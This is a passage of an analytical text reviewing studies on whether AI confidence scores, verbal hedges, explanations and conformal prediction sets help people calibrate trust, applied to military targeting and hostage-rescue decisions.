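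A leader can also decide in advance roughly how bad failure would have to be for her to refuse a rescue, and tell her staff that she always wants to hear the source of a figure. The briefing can then be very short: "About 70%, perhaps 60. That's our figure, from one informant. We would learn much more from a camera at four." This leaves out the simulation and the risk to the hostages during the wait, which she may have to ask about, but it gives her the number, its main weakness and a reason to consider waiting.

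It is uncertain whether a leader would take in the range under such pressure. The people in the experiments on brackets and ranges read at their own pace, and nobody was waiting for them to give an order.

Some decisions leave no time even to brief people on the value of waiting. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide, during a gun battle, and a Patriot crew may have only seconds. But the officers who write their standing orders have months to ask how often an alarm is false, how sure a crew must be before it fires, and what one more radar check would add.

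## Does showing a system's uncertainty on screen correct trust in it?

A briefer can tell a prime minister where a figure came from, but an operator at a console often has only what the screen shows. Some designers therefore treat misplaced trust as a fault in the display. They reason that if the screen showed a confidence level for each answer, people would follow the high-confidence answers and use their own judgment on the rest.

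*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of whether showing a system's uncertainty corrects trust in it. The researchers asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 American census sample earned more than $50,000 a year, from details such as age, education and occupation. Each worker made a prediction and then decided whether to use a model's prediction instead. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

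Workers who saw a confidence score above 80% chose the model's answer clearly more often than workers who saw no score, while lower scores made little difference. But seeing scores did not make workers' final answers more accurate. Inaccurate scores don't explain this result, because the researchers had checked that the scores matched the model's real accuracy. Users of many systems can't count on such a match.

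### When person and machine find the same cases hard

Zhang and colleagues think the scores failed to help because the same people were hard for both the workers and the model to judge. The workers had usually reached the same answer already when the model's confidence was high, and their own guesses were no better than the model's when its confidence was low.

In an invented example, a program and two officers each assess 100 buildings, and the table shows how many each assesses correctly.

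| | 60 buildings with a high score | 40 buildings with a low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Officer who finds the same buildings hard | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Officer who finds different buildings hard | 36 | 34 | 70 |

Suppose each officer follows the program when its score is high and their own judgement when the score is low, as the designers intend. The first officer gets 54 + 22 = 76 right, two fewer than if they had always followed the program. The second gets 54 + 34 = 88. The officers are equally good overall and use the display in the same way, but only the second gains from it.

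A blurred night image is hard for both software and officers to interpret, so when the software gives one a low score, the officer may be unable to judge it either. But a scout's report that the software never received can settle the cases that the images leave open. Some workers in the 2020 experiment knew a fact that their model lacked, the person's marital status, and it made no significant difference. However, this fact gave them little advantage, since the model was almost as accurate without it (83% instead of 84%).

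The experiment had only nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain. Its explanation matters more than its result because the arithmetic holds for any group of users.

### Learning what a score is worth

A 2022 study by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin, cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), found that a model's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. People who see how often a system is right might therefore learn to discount the stated confidence of a system that overstates it.

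Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. They showed 200 online volunteers a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. The volunteers had to say whether the AI was right, and they learned the outcome after each of 50 trials. The numbers of dots were equal, so volunteers could succeed only by learning this relationship.

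One group had an overconfident AI that was right only about half the time when it reported about 75% confidence. This group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten, while the share of the group's judgements that were correct rose from 55% to 87%. Another group had an AI that was right more often when it reported low confidence than when it reported high confidence. Late in the experiment, 44% of that group were still doing poorly.

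The task was unusually easy to learn because the AI's scores separated right answers from wrong ones so cleanly that someone using them perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Immediate feedback also seems to have been essential. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 study of persuasive assistants, people who learned after each conversation whether the assistant had been right came to rely more on helpful assistants than on unhelpful ones. People who received no feedback did not adjust, however many conversations they had.

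Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can correct for poor calibration, designers could tolerate more of it in return for other benefits. In a crisis this seems unwise, because a unit may wait weeks for feedback on what it hit. Training could provide that feedback sooner. The volunteers typically took about nine minutes, and operators could do a similar drill with confirmed images from earlier operations. They would learn how the system's scores related to the truth on those images, but that relationship may be different in the next war.

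### What people take "85%" to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied confidence displays for chatbots by interviewing eight users. Some took 85% confidence to mean an 85% probability that the answer was right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One assumed that a chatbot showing high confidence had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

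The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some screenshots showed a correct answer and others a wrong one. Some gave no indication of the answer's reliability, while others included sources, a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

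On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of a chatbot's answer at 3.77 on average when they saw a sign of high confidence and 3.62 when they saw a sign of low confidence. This difference is very small for signals meant to tell people whether to believe an answer. The researchers also report that the displays stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right, which is unsurprising because people no longer need a confidence score at that point. A more useful finding is that trust in the chatbot fell more after a confident mistake than after an unconfident one.

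Participants rated a single screenshot without having to make a decision, so a confidence display might have a larger effect on someone who must act. Their confusion about what the percentage meant probably extends beyond this study. An officer who thinks "85%" means "already verified" will check less than one who reads it as a 15% chance of error. A short label such as "estimated chance that this is a launcher" would at least prevent the "already verified" reading.

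### Hedges in words

Language models can also express doubt in a sentence. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose pieces only an AI can see. A person describes a piece, and the AI chooses one and places it. 210 British volunteers watched recordings of these exchanges and said whether they would accept each move. The AI chose the wrong piece in 64% of the moves.

| What volunteers saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
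|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and on no right ones | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with a hedge wherever the model's own estimates showed high uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

With the original message, volunteers could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Adding hedges to all the wrong moves and no others helped about as much as letting volunteers see the board. But the researchers could place the hedges this way only because they already knew which moves were wrong, and no real system has that information.

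The fourth row is closer to what a designer could build, and its results are much worse. Of the 42 moves hedged on the basis of the model's own uncertainty, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely above the 64% expected from placing hedges at random. Acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. Compared with the description alone, these hedges did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good moves from bad.

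An earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Poelitz and colleagues cite, had a similar result. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less willing to accept a model's answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. A system that hedges every answer could therefore lead people who trusted it too much to trust it too little.

The plain description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without reducing acceptance of right ones, because volunteers could compare the piece the AI described with the one they had asked for. In the hostage rescue, a scout could check "two-storey house with a blue gate, north of the well" against the building in view, whereas "target building identified" gives no details to check.

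### Explanations

Explanations help for a similar reason when the user can check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested them on two kinds of problem. The first was visual puzzles in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven people solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate (49%). In a second experiment with 100 people, neither written explanations nor heat maps of the image nor probabilities for each possible answer significantly improved on the AI's answer alone.

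The second kind of problem came from the logic section of the American law-school admission test. Eighty people, split into groups of 20, worked with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5%. With explanations, people accepted 89% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 62.5% without them. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. Showing probabilities did not help on these problems, although it had looked slightly better than the other displays on the visual puzzles.

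The results probably differ because readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, but still have to work out a pattern for themselves after reading a paragraph about it. With groups of 20, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a model that bases its answer on a short list of features users can inspect. In one of their two experiments, 363 volunteers classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the model listed features such as time pressure or a request to reply. On emails the model misclassified, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its verdict. Across all emails, the two groups' accuracy did not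 differ significantly (83% and 81%).

The two findings are compatible because the model was wrong on only two emails in ten, so a gain of 13 points on those emails adds less than three points overall. If a system is wrong once in 50 times, the same gain adds about a quarter of a point, which almost no experiment would detect. That gain could still be worth having if one of the errors puts a school on a target list. In the second experiment, 342 people sorted photographs of two similar sparrows. The researchers conclude from both experiments that this kind of model helps when a task seems difficult, the features are easy to recognise, and people correct the features the model got wrong.

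Explanations can also raise acceptance without improving judgement. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Max Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. The same may be true of the Israeli personnel whose aversion to a targeting system weakened when it gave explanations. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its decision. An officer convinced by such an explanation would not be checking the system's actual reasoning.

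### Prediction sets

A system can show several possible answers instead of attaching a score to one, with a longer list when it is more uncertain. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the list so that it contains the right answer a known share of the time. The standard version, which *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) sets out formally, needs only past cases with known answers and a program that scores each possible answer.

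Suppose a program sorts objects in satellite images into launchers, lorries, buses and farm machines. Engineers test it on 99 old images that it was not trained on and whose contents are confirmed. For each image they compute an error, which is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct answer. If the object was a lorry and the program gave "lorry" 70%, the error is 0.3.

The engineers rank the errors from smallest to largest. To include the right answer 90% of the time, they use the 90th error as the cut-off, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 0.85, the screen shows every answer for a new image whose error would be 0.85 or less, which means every answer the program rates at least 15% likely. If the program gives 60% to "launcher", 25% to "lorry", 10% to "bus" and 5% to "farm machine", the operator sees "launcher or lorry".

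This works because, if the new image comes from the same mix of cases as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked together. Its error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right answer is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the program's percentages are badly calibrated, because the engineers use them only to rank cases.

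Such lists can make people more accurate. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with 450 paid participants on three tasks, including naming objects in photographs and emotions in text. Participants were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer just as often, and the improvement was medium-sized on all three tasks. They also answered fastest with conformal lists on two tasks, but on the emotion task they were fastest with no list, since reading one takes time.

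A prime minister would find a list harder to use. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set doesn't show which of its answers is more credible. "North building or south building" could mean 88% and 12%, or 50% each. If a rescue required at least 67% confidence in one building, only the first split might justify it. A list is better suited to an operator deciding which images need a second look.

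### Why the guarantee lapses in a crisis

The 90% depends on new cases resembling the old ones. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), this assumption often fails, which can make the lists misleading. An enemy can make it fail on purpose, for example by starting to disguise launchers as lorries. The program may then give "launcher" a probability below 15% for many real launchers, and in those cases the list will leave out the right answer while the screen still shows 90%.

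The guarantee is an average over all kinds of object, so it can also fail when the mix of objects changes, even if each kind looks the same as before. For example, if 90% of the old objects were lorries, whose lists contained the right answer 94% of the time, and 10% were launchers, whose lists contained it 54% of the time, the average was 90%. If half of the objects in a new region are launchers, the average falls to 74%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this with medical images, where changing the mix of diagnoses was enough to break the guarantee.

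COVID-19 provided a larger test. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines several prediction tasks in which the lists were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On data like those the engineers had used to set the cut-offs, the lists did so between 84% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the task. After the pandemic changed the data, the range was 12% to 100%. Standard statistical tests detected the change in every task, but they could not distinguish the tasks where the method had collapsed from those where it still worked. An alarm that only detects a change in conditions would therefore be of little help to a commander, who already knows that conditions have changed.

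Engineers can reset the cut-off once they have confirmed cases from the new situation, so this remedy comes as late as it does for confidence scores. In the COVID-19 study, a method that adapts its cut-offs restored the average but made the lists substantially less informative. In the satellite example, a list that names all four kinds of object gives the operator no information, even though it is certain to contain the right one if the object is of a known kind.

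### Judging before seeing the advice

A headquarters can also require officers to record their own judgement before they see the system's answer. The main benefit is that agreement between the two then counts as evidence. In the earlier example, the hostages are in either the north or the south building, the software is right 90% of the time, and the officer is independently right 70% of the time. If both pick the same building, the chance that they are right is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. If the officer simply copies the software's answer, the chance stays at 90%.

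*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players. In one type of round, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams with AI did better than either people or AI alone. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.7% of the time and missed a correct AI suggestion 3.9% of the time. Explanations that cited particular clues in the question made teams more willing to abandon wrong answers.

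Confidence scores were most needed when a team and an AI disagreed, but choosing between them by the AI's confidence was hardly better than chance. When one of the two AIs repeated a team's wrong answer, the rate at which the team missed the other AI's correct suggestion rose to 64.5%, and the strongest teams were especially prone to this. The 95% in the hostage example assumes independent errors, but the quiz players often treated shared errors as confirmation.

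Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to change it. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch when the AI contradicted them. Neither study compared people who judged first with people who saw the advice straight away, so we can't tell how much judging first affected their results.

The time needed for independent judgements depends on the number of decisions. A prime minister's staff can write down their estimates for one rescue while the system is still running. But US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and at three minutes each, independent judgements would have taken over 50 hours of work. A commander could require them only for targets near homes, schools or hospitals, but outdated records may not show which targets those are. A ship's crew with four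 minutes to decide may not have time to write down their own estimates.

### From online volunteers to a command post

The experiments on scores, chatbot displays, hedges and inspectable features all used people recruited online, and little depended on their answers. Zhang's workers earned five cents for each correct prediction and lost two for each mistake, and Li and Steyvers paid one cent per correct judgement. In the puzzle experiment on hedges, participants said what they would do after watching somebody else's game.

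The percentages from such studies should not go into a military manual. Higher stakes could make officers examine a low score more carefully, or make them refuse every target marked as uncertain. A confidence display is also useful only if its users know things the system does not. Officers might, because they have knowledge that volunteers lack. There is less reason to expect a benefit where the system draws on the same reports as its users.

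The arguments about shared errors and changing cases carry over better, because they do not depend on who took part.

The quiz players are the closest of these groups to a headquarters staff because they were experts who worked in teams and wanted to win. In another type of round, their AI teammates could answer on their own, and the players could silence one they no longer trusted. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing AIs. But 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came later than was best, often after it had lost the team points, even though the players learned within moments whether each answer was right.
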